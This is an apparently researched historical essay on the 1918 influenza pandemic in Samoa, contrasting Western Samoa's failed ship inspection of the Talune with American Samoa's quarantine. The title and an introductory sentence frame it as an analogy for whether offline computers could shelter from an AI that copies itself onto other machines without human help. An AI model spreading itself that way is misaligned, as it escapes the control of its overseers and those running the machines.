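# Island quarantine in the 1918 influenza pandemic, and whether offline computers could be refuges from self-copying AI

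## What does a reader need to know about influenza, ships and Samoa in 1918?

In November and December 1918, influenza killed about a fifth of the people of Western Samoa, a Pacific colony then under New Zealand military rule. American Samoa, a smaller colony under the US Navy, lies less than 50 km to the east and recorded no influenza deaths. Its governor had quarantined arriving ships, while officials in Western Samoa let an infected steamer into port.

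A 1919 commission of inquiry, whose report is reproduced in the archive Papers Past, reported that Western Samoa had 38,302 people at the end of September 1918 and 7,542 influenza deaths by the end of December. Later estimates are higher. NZHistory, a New Zealand government history site, gives 8,500 deaths, or 22 percent of the population, and McLane (2013), in *Paradise Locked*, estimates that a quarter of the people died. American Samoa had only about 8,000 people, but McLane calls it the largest state known to have had no influenza deaths in the pandemic.

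People cite the two colonies as evidence that some communities can escape even the worst epidemic, but they still argue over how much the case proves. McLane finds little dispute that American Samoa's quarantine worked, but the cause is harder to establish elsewhere. Markel, Stern and colleagues (2006), in *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic*, studied six American communities that had at most one influenza death each while their precautions lasted, and could not prove that the precautions were the reason in any of them. One of the six, Fletcher in Vermont, had 737 inhabitants and may have been lucky. Researchers are still adding cases. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* lists eight settlements that turned travellers away and reported no deaths from pneumonia or influenza in the first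 wave there, although trails and railways joined them to infected towns. Some people now hope that isolation could protect computers too. If an AI system could install working copies of itself on other machines without human help, machines with no network connection might escape it.

### The pandemic

The influenza of 1918 came in three waves: a mild one in the spring, a catastrophic one in the autumn, and a third in the winter of 1918–19 that was mostly less severe and missed some countries. The account of the first wave in Humphreys (2018), *The influenza of 1918*, begins with a well-documented outbreak at an army camp in Kansas. American troops carried the disease across the country by train and then overseas by ship. It made many people ill but killed few of them. The second wave broke out at the end of August in three ports thousands of miles apart, Freetown in Sierra Leone, Brest in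 France and Boston in the United States, and by the end of the year it had reached almost every country. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* places most of the pandemic's deaths within four months of that autumn. The second wave reached the Pacific in November.

Nobody has settled why the second wave was so much worse. Humphreys thinks the virus had probably mutated. The mutation may have made the virus more dangerous to each patient, or it may have helped the virus spread, so that about 5 percent of patients still died but far more people caught it. Short, Kedzierska and van de Sandt (2018), in *Back to the Future*, describe a candidate, a small change in the surface protein that the virus uses to attach to cells. The change makes the virus better suited to the human upper airway, and it appears more often in samples from autumn victims than in samples from spring ones. But very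 little virus from 1918 survives, and they do not claim that this change explains the jump in deaths.

Most of the dead had bacterial pneumonia as well as influenza. The virus damaged the lining of the airways, bacteria that people commonly carry got into the lungs, and in 1918 doctors had no antibiotics. Victims usually died seven to ten days after their first symptoms.

Ordinary influenza kills infants and the old, but the 1918 virus also killed large numbers of adults between 20 and 40. A common explanation is that people born before the influenza pandemic of 1889 had some immunity from exposure to a related virus in childhood, and younger people did not. Short and colleagues add that in some remote populations the old died at high rates too, most likely because the earlier virus had never reached them. People who caught the mild spring influenza also had some protection in the autumn.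 A place that few ships visited might have had neither kind of immunity, which would have made it more vulnerable to the autumn virus.

Estimates of the pandemic's worldwide death toll have more than doubled since the 1920s. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* gives a figure of about 21.5 million from the 1920s, 24.7 to 39.3 million from a 1991 recalculation, and around 50 million from a 2002 estimate, with 100 million as the upper limit. The estimates depend heavily on how far researchers trust the death registers of the time. Japan's registers yield between 257,000 and 481,000 deaths, but Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts for each prefecture instead and estimated about two million.

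For comparison between places the useful number is the crude death rate, meaning deaths divided by the whole population, sick or not. Chandra cites conservative estimates for the world of 1.66 to 2.77 percent, or about 17 to 28 deaths per 1,000 people. The commission's count for Western Samoa works out at 197 per 1,000, seven to twelve times as high. (Short and colleagues print a worldwide rate of 2.5 to 5 per 1,000, which does not fit their own total of 50 million dead in a world of roughly 1.8 billion people.)

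### Influenza aboard ship

Influenza spreads in what people cough and breathe out, mostly over a few feet. Researchers did not isolate the virus until 1933, but doctors had understood long before then how influenza spread and how to avoid it. In 1913 the health officer in American Samoa warned people that discharges from the nose and mouth spread the disease, and told them to keep healthy children and old people away from anyone with a cold.

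The infection also runs its course quickly. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith (2024), in *Transoceanic pathogen transfer in the age of sail and steam*, assume an average of two days between catching influenza and becoming infectious, then three days of being infectious. The incubation period, the time before a person feels ill, is also about two days. An infected passenger may therefore seem well for the first two days and remains a danger for roughly five. If that passenger infects nobody, the ship is usually free of influenza after a week at sea, but each new case starts another five days or so of risk.

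A ship carried influenza to its destination only if the chain of cases lasted as long as the voyage. The chain could break by chance, when the first patients infected no one, or because everybody who could catch the disease had already had it. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith simulated both outcomes, starting every voyage with a single infected person. They varied R0, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. Their test case was a ship of 100 people with no immunity and an imaginary respiratory virus that progressed about half as fast as influenza. With R0 below about 0.8, the first patient usually infected no one else. With R0 above about 5, the virus spread through the ship and died out in 35 to 55 days. The longest outbreaks came at values around 2, where the infection kept spreading without running out of people to infect too soon. With influenza's actual timing,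 a ship of 100 people was very unlikely to carry the virus for more than 100 days at any R0.

Sailing ships took three or four months to get from Britain to Australia, so for a long time distance alone gave the Pacific a good deal of protection from influenza. Steamships removed much of that protection because they often cut the journey time by half or more, carried more people and sailed more often.

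The same model gives surprisingly low risks for some steam voyages. The *Boonah*, an Australian troopship, took 17 days to sail from Durban in South Africa to Fremantle in late 1918 with about 1,100 people aboard. Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith put the chance of influenza surviving that trip at 0.5 percent. It did survive, and Alahakoon, Taylor and McCaw (2023), in *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships*, found 470 infections among the people aboard in the quarantine service's records. The low estimate is not a reliable guide to 1918 because the model assumed that only 5 percent of those aboard could catch the disease. That may be reasonable for a familiar infection, but 44 percent of the people on the *Boonah* caught this one.

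Alahakoon and colleagues studied four ships in all. Their counts cover the voyage and the time in quarantine afterwards.

| Ship | Voyage | Days at sea | People aboard | Infected | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Manuka* | Wellington to Sydney | 6 | 203 | 41 | 1 |
| *Medic* | Wellington to Sydney | 10 | 989 | 313 | 23 |
| *Boonah* | Durban to Fremantle | 17 | 1,080 | 470 | 16 |
| *Devon* | Suez to Fremantle | 33 | 1,096 | 95 | 0 |

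Their middle estimates of R0 on these ships range from about 2.5 to 6.4, compared with the roughly 1.5 that Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith take as typical of influenza on land. Crowded decks and shared air would explain the difference. But these four outbreaks were worse than most. Of the 79 ships in the Australian records whose people caught influenza before or during a voyage from overseas, only 22 reported 20 or more cases at sea. A port officer in 1918 could not have known from the length of a voyage alone whether the infection had died out on the way.

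### One people, two colonies

Foreign powers divided the Samoan islands, a single archipelago whose people shared a culture and a religion. In the late nineteenth century Germany, Britain and the United States backed rival chiefs through decades of intermittent war. German and American forces were close to fighting each other when a cyclone stopped them. In 1899 the three governments agreed on a partition without consulting the Samoans. Germany took the islands west of longitude 171° W, chiefly Upolu and Savai'i, with most of the land and people. The United States took the islands to the east, chiefly Tutuila. Britain was left free to pursue its interests in Tonga and the Solomon Islands.

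The Americans wanted Pago Pago Bay on Tutuila, one of the best harbours in the South Pacific, as a coaling station. The navy ran the whole territory as an extension of the base, under a commandant who also held the title of governor. Tutuila is steep, with little farmland, and attracted few traders. The western islands had large European-owned plantations and a busy commercial port at Apia, on Upolu. When war broke out in 1914, New Zealand seized the German colony at Britain's request, mainly for its communications station, and met no armed resistance. Its small military administration changed little of what the Germans had set up.

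The border between the two colonies mattered far less to Samoans than to customs officers. People on one side can see the other on a clear day, and families crossed for funerals, births and the ceremonies around chiefly titles. Custom required people to marry outside their own kin, which was hard to do within the small population of the east, so many families had members in both colonies. Children from American Samoa went to mission schools on Upolu. Samoans were also expert sailors who could land on any quiet beach, so a quarantine that covered only steamers would have left that route open.

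Steamers reached Samoa on two main routes. The Union Steamship Company's *Talune* made a monthly supply run from Auckland to Fiji, Tonga and Western Samoa. Mail and freight ships between San Francisco and Australia stopped at Hawaii and Pago Pago, about one a month in each direction. Ships bound for Apia sometimes made a side trip to Pago Pago, and smaller vessels sailed between the colonies. Pago Pago still received few ships. McLane counts 55 arrivals from overseas ports in 1911 and 65 in 1913, little more than one a week. It was the only port in American Samoa where ships from outside the territory could legally land.

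The *Sonoma* reached Pago Pago from San Francisco on 3 November 1918 after an influenza outbreak on board, and the *Talune* brought the disease from Auckland to Apia on 7 November.

### The language of quarantine

In everyday speech, "quarantine" covers almost any separation of the sick from the healthy, and officials in 1918 used the word for both groups. The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs disease control at borders, define it more narrowly. In the text that accompanies WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), quarantine applies to people who may have been exposed but are not ill, and isolation to people who are ill or contaminated. The difference matters with influenza because a port that isolates only the visibly sick will admit a passenger who caught the virus yesterday. Maritime quarantine,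 the kind that Pago Pago used, keeps a ship's passengers and crew apart from the shore until the port judges them free of infection.

In protective sequestration, a community that is still healthy shuts itself off before an infection arrives. Markel and colleagues, who coined the term, describe a place that forbids its own people to leave, keeps visitors outside a perimeter, usually quarantines the few it admits, and uses water, mountains or remoteness as a barrier where it can. A geographic refuge is any place whose distance, barriers or border controls keep an infection out while it spreads elsewhere. An island can be a geographic refuge without any quarantine policy if no ships call there.

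Pratique is permission for a ship to land people and goods at a port, given once port officials judge the ship free of infection. From 1902, the health officer at Pago Pago had orders to board every incoming ship and decide whether to grant pratique before anyone else could approach.

A bill of health is a certificate about disease at the port a ship has left. Stein (1992), in *Bill of Health*, distinguishes a clean bill, for a port with no known infectious disease, from a suspected bill, for a port where disease was only rumoured, and a foul bill, for a port where it was present. Cassar explains in *Further Bills of Health from Malta* that a clean bill let passengers and crew go ashore at their destination, while a foul one could get the ship turned away or sent to a quarantine harbour. The system relied on officials at the port of departure. If they had not recognised an epidemic, or did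 not think the disease worth recording, a ship carrying the infection could sail with a clean bill.

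## How did influenza enter Western Samoa, and why did so many die?

The ship *Talune* left Auckland on 30 October 1918 with a clean bill of health, although influenza was epidemic in the city and two of the crew had just gone ashore sick. The main record of what followed is the report of the Samoan Epidemic Commission (1919). New Zealand's Governor-General appointed its three members to find out how the disease reached Western Samoa and whether any servant of the Crown was to blame. They took evidence in New Zealand, Fiji, and Western and American Samoa, and travelled to Apia on the *Talune*.

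### From Auckland to Apia

In the week before the voyage, the ship had sailed to Lyttelton, in New Zealand's South Island, and a mild influenza had spread among the people aboard on the way there and back. At Auckland a doctor examined two sick crewmen, diagnosed "simple influenza" and sent them ashore. The shipping company later denied a newspaper story that the men were too ill to walk off. Its local manager said, in a letter printed in the Auckland Star's *Epidemic Commission* (1919), that one of them, the ship's carpenter, had wandered about the wharves looking for a replacement. He wrote to defend the company, but his letter also confirms that Auckland's port health officer knew about fevers among the crew before the ship sailed.

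The *Talune* reached Suva, in Fiji, on 4 November. Health officers examined the people aboard, confirmed that the ship had influenza and quarantined it at the wharf. But local passengers still went ashore, and Fijian labourers unloaded the cargo. The Union Steamship Company usually hired about ninety of these men for each round trip to work the cargo at later ports, so about ninety more people who could catch influenza sailed on with the ship.

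The captain, Mawson, had guessed that the illness was influenza but still signed the usual declaration that the ship was free of infectious disease. He told the commission he had not known that influenza "was then an infectious disease". He may have meant that the law did not yet list it as one.

Officials at Levuka, the next Fijian port, quarantined the ship again on 6 November, and it left for Apia that evening. It anchored there at 9.35 a.m. on 7 November by Samoan time, which ran a day behind New Zealand's. (Some accounts give other dates. NZHistory's *Influenza hits Samoa* has 4 November, which is the day the ship reached Suva.)

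By then at least six passengers had influenza, three of them seriously, and some of the crew and the Fijian labourers were ill too. The ship left Apia the next day, and when it reached Vava'u in Tonga two days later, 70 of 85 labourers were sick. Fifteen of them died in quarantine after returning to Suva. Given the two-day incubation period, many of the sick labourers had probably caught influenza before they finished work at Apia.

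Captain Atkinson, the port health officer at Apia, inspected the ship in the customary way, with everyone aboard filing past while he or a colleague ticked names off a list. The second officer got up for the inspection and then went back to bed. Atkinson saw that a young Samoan servant named Ta'u was unwell, told her to go home and promised to visit her later. She died the next day. A missionary, Paul Cane, went ashore with a high fever and visited a bank and a trader before going to hospital, where he recovered. Field's *Tales of Time* quotes Tuatagaloa, a Samoan who was waiting in a boat alongside to meet his daughter. During the inspection he heard a man call down from the deck, "there is sickness in this boat!"

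Mawson told Atkinson that health aboard was as usual, apart from some colds and seasickness. He did not mention the quarantines at Suva and Levuka, and nobody had entered any illness in the ship's log, although the law required it. McLane writes in *A blunder which amounts to a crime* that the captain told sick passengers and crew to hide their condition. The commission did not make that charge, but it found "a want of frankness" among officers, crew and passengers, all of whom wanted to avoid a delay.

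Atkinson did get one hint from the chief steward, who mentioned that nobody had been free to go ashore at Suva, but that "it was all right" at Levuka. Atkinson concluded that there must have been some disease in Suva and that the authorities had been protecting the ship from it. He asked no further questions and gave the ship health clearance.

### The safeguards that failed

The clean bill of health gave little assurance even when it was issued. Shipping companies in New Zealand obtained these certificates without consulting the Department of Public Health, and doctors did not yet have to report influenza to the authorities. The commission thought the certificate should still have mentioned influenza, because the ship was going to the islands and medical men knew that illnesses mild in Europeans could kill many islanders. Officials at Apia seem to have thought that a clean bill vouched for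 the health of the people aboard as well as the port. Atkinson was reassured by one issued at Levuka, even though officials there had just quarantined the ship.

New Zealand made influenza notifiable on 6 November, two days before the *Talune* reached Apia by New Zealand's calendar. Neither the Health Department nor the Defence Department radioed the news to Samoa, although New Zealand soldiers were stationed there. Atkinson testified that he would not have cleared the ship if he had known. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the commission accepted that the departments owed the people of the islands at least one radio message.

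Officials in Apia probably did not know of the serious outbreak before the *Talune* arrived, but this is not certain. Tyquin, in *Problems in paradise*, quotes the diary of the Principal Medical Officer, who wrote that the garrison learned of a serious outbreak in Auckland and Suva only from newspapers the ship had brought. The commission reached the same conclusion. But *Influenza at Samoa*, a newspaper report from the following January, quotes an American living in Apia who remembered news of the influenza arriving about a week before the ship. He may have heard that there was influenza in the region without learning how dangerous it was. The medical officer's diary is better evidence of what officials knew, though he had a reputation to protect.

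The health service at the port was hardly a service at all. Atkinson had never done the job before, and his superior, Surgeon-General Skerman, had given him no instructions. Neither man knew that the port had any quarantine regulations of its own. In fact officials were working from three different sets:

- The police enforced an ordinance from the 1890s, when Germany, Britain and the United States had jointly supervised Samoa. It listed influenza as an infectious disease and let the health officer add any other disease he thought dangerous.
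- A German ordinance of 1913 had replaced it, as the head of the police discovered only during the inquiry. Influenza was not on the German list.
- Skerman believed that New Zealand's regulations applied.

Atkinson therefore had enough authority to hold the ship under the rules the police were actually using. Some time after 7 November, the same police chief won convictions under the old ordinance against four men who had visited a quarantined vessel in the harbour.

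The commission criticised the inspection most severely. It argued that if Atkinson had taken every temperature, no qualified officer could have let the passengers land at once "without being guilty of criminal carelessness". Atkinson objected that this would hold up a ship for days, but the commissioners had found that it took two or three hours on much larger liners, and they estimated one hour for the *Talune*. Temperature checks would not have detected the newly infected, but several people aboard had obvious influenza, and finding any one of them would have justified detaining everyone.

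The lack of warning cannot be the whole explanation, because the American government had not warned Pago Pago either, and the health officer there quarantined a ship because of what he found aboard. McLane looks for the deeper cause in how each colony worked. Apia received three times as many foreign ships as Pago Pago, and its traders and planters would have resented delays. Colonel Robert Logan, who governed Western Samoa for New Zealand, had little guidance from Wellington, no medical advice on quarantine and few facilities for it, so he waited for orders. McLane's account helps to explain why Apia had no working quarantine system, but it explains less about why Atkinson passed the ship on the morning of 7 November, because as far as the commission's report shows, nobody weighed trade against health in that decision.

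### The epidemic and its death toll

Samoans who had travelled on the *Talune* went directly to their villages, and Logan thought this was why the disease spread so fast. He also believed that Cane had carried it through the islands, but Field considers it highly unlikely that Cane was the only source. He describes a pastor who walked west from Apia along the north coast of Upolu, collecting money for the church and spreading influenza. Crowds also gathered around a bonfire in Apia to celebrate the armistice, whereas Auckland had banned most public gatherings. Within a week of the ship's arrival, influenza was epidemic on Upolu.

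Savai'i lies about 20 miles from Upolu at the nearest point. According to Field, the infection reached it within four days, and he blames official inaction for losing any chance to protect it. Some parts of the island had more time before the deaths began. The Coconet's *Tales of Time* series draws on the diary of Mamea Taulaga, who lived at Safune on the north coast. He noted a strange illness on 17 November, and people in his district began to die on 25 November, eighteen days after the *Talune* anchored. A ban on travel between the islands, or a guard on the roads into a district, might still have helped in that time.

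The commission printed a count of deaths up to 31 December, compiled by the Department of Native Affairs at Apia. The percentages below are recalculated from the commission's numbers.

| | Population before | Deaths | Share lost, Upolu | Share lost, Savai'i | Share lost, both islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10,988 | 3,265 | 30.4% | 28.5% | 29.7% |
| Women | 12,327 | 2,704 | 22.0% | 21.8% | 21.9% |
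| Children | 14,863 | 1,573 | 11.0% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| Everyone | 38,178 | 7,542 | 20.1% | 19.1% | 19.8% |

The report gives the total loss as 19.62 percent in one place and an average of 20.606 percent in another. The first figure is an average of the percentages for the two islands, as though Savai'i had as many people as Upolu, and the second is a similar average of the rates for men, women and children. Neither mistake changes the overall rate much. The population "after" the epidemic is always exactly the population before it minus the deaths, so it cannot be used to check the count. A letter that a private in the garrison wrote from Apia on 17 December, which a newspaper printed under the title *Influenza*, provides a partial check. He put the deaths on Upolu at 4,300 out of 22,000 people, or about one in five, and added that the first estimates had been too low.

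Men died at nearly three times the rate of children. That fits the pandemic's high death rate among young adults, but it does not explain why men died at a much higher rate than women. McLane writes that half of Western Samoa's most productive age group died. That is hard to believe unless the group was narrow, because the commission's table shows that about 26 percent of all adults died.

The later figure of 8,500 deaths, or 22 percent, also comes from the commission, but it is much less certain than the first. The commissioners were told that the death rate had stayed abnormally high after December, and they thought it "might be safe to assume" a total of 8,500. They did not list the extra 958 deaths. The two figures soon became mixed up. *Influenza Death-Roll*, a newspaper report on the findings, gave 8,500 victims but a population loss of 19.62 percent, which belongs to the lower count.

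McLane's "at least 24 percent" would mean about 9,200 deaths. He does not explain in the article how he got this figure, though the American at Apia reported that many residents already put the total above 9,000. Shanks (2018), in *The 'Influenza' Vaccine Used during the Samoan Pandemic of 1918*, prefers a range of 8,000 to 9,000. The count of 7,542 is best read as a minimum for the last weeks of 1918, and 8,500 as a reasonable guess at the total death toll.

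### Why was the death rate so high?

The *Talune* carried the same virus to three territories within a week. McLane (2013), in *Setting a Barricade against the East Wind*, estimates that Fiji lost about 5 percent of its people and Tonga between 4 and 8 percent. Western Samoa lost at least 20 percent, so much of the difference must be due to something other than the virus.

So many died partly because almost everybody fell ill at once. At Papauta, a girls' boarding school near Apia, 70 of the 104 pupils were in bed and 30 were convalescent ten days after the ship arrived, and in the end only one girl escaped infection. When a whole household is sick, nobody can fetch water or cook. Shanks calls the delivery of food and water to homes a critical problem, and European residents organised some of it. An eyewitness whom Field quotes went into Vaimoso, a village on the edge of Apia, and found every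 house closed up with mats, with the sick, the dying and the dead lying together in the dark. Field also tells of a girl who visited her sick parents, talked to them, slept between them, and woke to find both dead.

Without antibiotics, patients depended heavily on others to bring them food and water and keep them clean and warm. Influenza infected about 90 percent of the garrison's soldiers, according to the Principal Medical Officer's diary, but killed seven. Having a medical corps and army rations may have helped the soldiers survive, but they had also grown up in New Zealand, where earlier influenza may have left them some immunity.

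The commissioners wrote that practically all the Samoans were "down with influenza or fright" and could not or would not help themselves, but their own evidence gives reason to doubt the latter claim. Logan visited the school at Papauta on 17 November and mistook convalescent girls walking about in the paddock for healthy people who were shirking. The commission found that he had acted hastily in his dealings with the school and had wrongly accused the two women who ran it of doing nothing to help. They had been nursing, feeding and burying people, and the principal had only just got out of bed herself.

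The medical service made matters worse. A group of women who had walked miles every day to carry food from house to house became exhausted and tried to gather the sick into an auxiliary hospital in Apia's Market Hall. Skerman encouraged the plan but rejected it the next day because the General Hospital still had room, although many Samoans refused to go there. Staff sent the patients home. On Savai'i, villagers complained that Dr James, the medical officer at Tuasivi, had never visited a Samoan patient, even in his own village. James replied that he had been too busy handing out medicine to callers and that nobody had told him to make visits. Skerman admitted giving James no written instructions. The commission thought that visits within three miles of James's house would have prevented much suffering and possibly saved many lives. It also praised the doctors as individuals and noted that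 Atkinson had kept working with a fever.

McLane blames the plantation economy for a famine across the islands while people were recovering from influenza. He also thinks the pattern of settlement had helped the virus spread quickly. Chiefs in many villages told the commission that the military had shared out food unequally. The commissioners were surprised that so few men had managed to distribute as much as they did.

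Outside help came late. On 19 November Logan's administration telegraphed Wellington for doctors, but the government refused because New Zealand needed all of them at home. Australia, which the pandemic had not yet reached in force, agreed to send the cruiser HMAS *Encounter*. The ship left Sydney on 24 November and landed six surgeons and about twenty medical staff at Apia on 3 December. Tyquin reports about 50 deaths a day at that point, but the epidemic was already waning. The Australians helped bury the dead and gave injections of a vaccine made from killed bacteria, which contained no influenza virus. Most Samoans had already had the disease, and Shanks found no figures on whether the vaccine helped.

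The breakdown of care was probably not enough by itself to produce Western Samoa's death rate of 20 percent. McLane describes how Tonga's political system collapsed during the epidemic and left ordinary people to look after themselves, but Tonga lost a far smaller share of its population. Researchers have also proposed a lack of earlier exposure to influenza as a cause, and the later experience of other islands is relevant to this explanation.

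The epidemic killed much of Samoa's leadership. Field reports that the Fono a Faipule, a council of Samoan representatives, had 31 members when the *Talune* arrived and seven afterwards. The London Missionary Society, a Protestant mission, lost 28 of the 40 members of its council of elders and more than 100 village pastors. Both councils lost at least 70 percent of their members, far above the death rate for men in general. James Ah Sue, the editor of the *Samoa Times*, collapsed and died after bringing out the issue of 15 November, and NZHistory records that the next week's issue never appeared. The private who wrote home in December said the newspaper had lost six of its nine people.

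### Did Logan refuse American help?

The best-known charge against Logan is that American Samoa offered medical help and he turned it down. NZHistory lists this among the survivors' complaints, and Tyquin states it as fact. The charge is based on a radiogram of 20 November from John Poyer, the governor of American Samoa, which the commission printed in full.

Poyer addressed the message to the American consul at Apia, whose household had influenza. He regretted the severity of the epidemic and hoped that a Mrs Mitchell would soon recover. He wrote that American Samoa had no cases yet and that, to keep it that way, he would hold all vessels from Apia in "absolute quarantine" for five days before they could exchange mail or cargo. He asked the consul to tell the authorities of this decision. The message ended: "Please inform me if we can be of any service or assistance."

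Logan read the radiogram in the post office. He later testified that he had taken the last sentence as an offer to help Mrs Mitchell. He said Poyer normally wrote to him directly on Samoan affairs, and only the part about quarantine seemed to concern him. The text partly supports him, because Poyer asked the consul to pass on the decision about ships and then made the offer without asking for it to be passed on too. But "any service or assistance" is broad language in a message that opens with the epidemic, and Logan had asked Wellington for doctors the day before, so he had good reason to find out what it meant. The commission called the message "somewhat ambiguous" and accepted that Logan might easily have read it as he did. It also recorded no reply in which he declined anything, so "refused" is too strong a word for what he did with the radiogram.

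The commission still blamed Logan, for reasons that do not depend on the radiogram. Pago Pago was ten hours away by steamer and had at least three qualified naval doctors, as well as trained orderlies. Somebody had suggested to Logan that he look for outside help, and the commissioners believed that even two or three more doctors would have been "of immense assistance". He should have asked, whatever Poyer had written. Nobody can tell how many lives this would have saved. Most people on Upolu had probably caught the virus by 20 November, but help from Pago Pago could have arrived more than a week before the Australians, when much of Savai'i was just falling ill.

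Instead, after the Americans turned away a boat carrying mail from Apia, Logan ordered his radio station on 28 November to stop communicating with Pago Pago, and did not tell the Americans. He explained that he had only one operator fit for work, and that the man needed the hour and a half a day that these messages took. The operator contradicted nearly all of this under oath, testifying that he was working six hours a day and had not complained, that messages to and from Pago Pago took about twenty minutes, and that the order had astonished him. The commission concluded that Logan either did not know how the station was running or had closed the link "in a moment of exasperation".

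The commissioners wrote that he had done "splendid work" during the epidemic, visiting villages, organising food and burying the dead with his own hands.

### Blame and apology

Besides criticizing Logan, the commission found that Atkinson had failed in his duty by letting the ship in, and Mawson by keeping quiet about the quarantines. It also found that one or both of the New Zealand departments had failed to send a warning. It wanted captains to sign a full health declaration, with criminal penalties for lying, and only the Health Department to issue bills of health. The commissioners saw how little had changed on their own voyage to Apia, when the *Talune* picked up three passengers from the quarantine island at Suva two days before the men could legally have landed in the town.

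Logan left Samoa early in 1919 and never returned. In a report that August, he predicted that the Samoans' anger would be "temporary" and that, "like children", they would get over it. His successor, Colonel Tate, found them "deeply incensed". *Guardians and Wards*, a study of the Mau, the Samoan movement against New Zealand's rule, describes how educated Samoans and sympathetic Europeans circulated the commission's findings. One of the people who did so was the trader Olaf Nelson. Cane had visited him on 7 November 1918 while ill with a fever. Nelson spent four months in bed and lost his mother, sister, brother and sister-in-law within six days.

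Foreign ships had been bringing influenza, whooping cough, mumps, measles and dysentery to Samoa since the 1830s, and *Guardians and Wards* treats anger over these epidemics as one of several origins of the Mau. The minister Sir Maui Pomare attacked his own country's record in New Zealand's parliament, and *The Revolt of the Samoans* took up his charge that New Zealanders were responsible for the deaths of more than a quarter of Western Samoa's people. The 1918 influenza was the first complaint in the Mau's 1929 petition to King George V. That December, New Zealand police fired on unarmed protesters in Apia and killed at least nine people, including the Mau leader Tupua Tamasese Lealofi III. Western Samoa became independent in 1962.

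In *Address to state luncheon, Samoa*, Clark (2002), then New Zealand's prime minister, formally apologised for the injustices of the early administration. She spoke in Apia on 3 June, at celebrations of forty years of Samoan independence. She acknowledged "with regret" the decision to let the *Talune* dock with influenza aboard, and called the epidemic preventable. She did not mention the supposed American offer. "Decision" suggests more deliberation than the commission had found, since Atkinson did not understand what he was admitting. But the commission's evidence does support her on prevention, at least for this one ship. A radio message, an honest captain or an hour spent taking temperatures would probably have been enough to stop it.

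Samoan leaders disagreed about whether the apology was needed. RNZ's *Mixed reaction in Samoa to NZ government apology* (2002) reported that Prime Minister Tuilaepa Sailele implied the two countries had settled the matter when they signed their Treaty of Friendship. Tupua Tamasese Efi, a former prime minister and a nephew of the Mau leader killed in 1929, told RNZ that the apology was significant because no New Zealand government had admitted the wrong before.

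## How did American Samoa keep influenza out?

Influenza reached the harbour at Pago Pago on 3 November 1918, four days before the *Talune* brought it to Apia in Western Samoa. It arrived on the mail steamer *Sonoma*, which was sailing from San Francisco to Sydney. Fourteen people aboard had developed influenza since San Francisco, and one had died.

### The *Sonoma* in port

Two passengers still had pneumonia when the ship arrived. According to McLane, naval station staff took them ashore and kept them in strict isolation in the dispensary. Passengers bound for Western Samoa had to spend five days in quarantine, while staff fumigated their belongings and took their temperatures regularly. Nobody else aboard could land or meet residents of the territory, and no infections followed.

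Holding passengers who seemed well was probably the most useful of these measures. Any doctor could have picked out the two passengers with pneumonia, who may no longer have been infectious. Influenza's incubation period is about two days, so most passengers who had caught the virus on the ship would have fallen ill within the five days. Five days would be too short if passengers infected each other during the wait, but the temperature checks gave the doctors a chance to notice. Officials in Fiji let local passengers off the *Talune* at once. *Maritime Quarantine, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (2008) classes Fiji's policy as partial quarantine, which failed there and in Tahiti.

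The passengers quarantined at Pago Pago were bound for Apia, so the quarantine briefly protected Western Samoa too. Their five days would have ended around 8 November, but the *Talune* had landed its own passengers at Apia on 7 November.

The station's quarantine quarters were on Goat Island, an islet in the harbour, where staff could prepare room for ten people within two hours, but there was no housing for crews. In 1917 the governor, John Poyer, had described the usual procedure: the crew of a quarantined ship stayed aboard at a mooring offshore, with guards around it in boats, and acutely ill passengers could land only if they lived in American Samoa. The staff do not seem to have followed this exactly with the *Sonoma*. They brought the two patients ashore, and the Samoan Epidemic Commission reported that the ship was quarantined alongside the wharf, as the *Talune* was at Suva. A berth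 at the wharf makes it easier for people to slip ashore or for dock workers to come aboard, so the quarantine relied heavily on the guards.

The naval doctors had practice at quarantine. In 1908 a ship arrived with a case of measles, and a rigid quarantine kept the disease off the islands, though measles got through in 1911. In 1913 the station held passengers from smallpox ports on three occasions. That year a ship also landed passengers at Apia before the end of the fourteen days that doctors considered necessary for smallpox. The captain and Apia's port officer saw no risk, but Surgeon C. F. Ely, the health officer at Pago Pago, asked his governor to declare Apia an infected port, writing that in quarantine work "if there is any doubt give the dangerous disease the benefit".

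Ships' masters at Pago Pago also had to fill in a form, which the commission reprinted. They had to state whether anyone aboard had been sick in the last three weeks and, if so, with what symptoms. Asking about symptoms left less room for evasion than the general declaration that the captain of the *Talune* signed at Suva. But the form relied on the master's honesty, and it had no question about whether another port had quarantined the ship. The commission thought the form should have been fuller.

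### Governor or health officer?

The usual account credits Poyer. McLane writes that at the end of October Poyer, on his own initiative, ordered a quarantine against all traffic from outside the colony. Washington had sent no instructions about influenza, but Poyer read the daily radio briefings and the newspapers that came by ship twice a month. Droessler, in *American Samoa has Succeeded in Fighting Covid-19 While the U.S. Government Failed*, gives the same date and adds that the briefings came from navy headquarters and that Poyer had been following the pandemic for months.

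The commission, which visited Pago Pago in June 1919, heard a different account. According to its report, the port's health officer examined the *Sonoma*, found the two pneumonia cases and decided to quarantine the ship, although the territory had received no official information about how serious the epidemic was in the United States. The report mentions no earlier order from the governor. It says that officials took stricter precautions once they knew influenza had broken out on Upolu.

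Some of this conflict may be a matter of wording. Poyer could have been well informed by radio bulletins about influenza in American cities without receiving an official warning. The health officer inspected every incoming ship, so he would have examined the *Sonoma* whatever Poyer had said, and he may have been applying the governor's policy when he did. But if Poyer had already ordered a quarantine against all outside traffic, the health officer had little left to decide.

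The evidence for the October order is limited, given its importance to the story. McLane takes it from Alfred Crosby's 1976 history of the pandemic and does not cite the order itself, although he reproduces the one that Poyer issued on 23 November. Droessler's agreement adds little unless he had a separate source. The commission was much closer to the events, but Poyer had left by the time it visited, and his successor, Warren Terhune, hosted it. It is safe to say that officials at Pago Pago quarantined an infected ship on 3 November, but it is less certain that the governor had closed the port before then.

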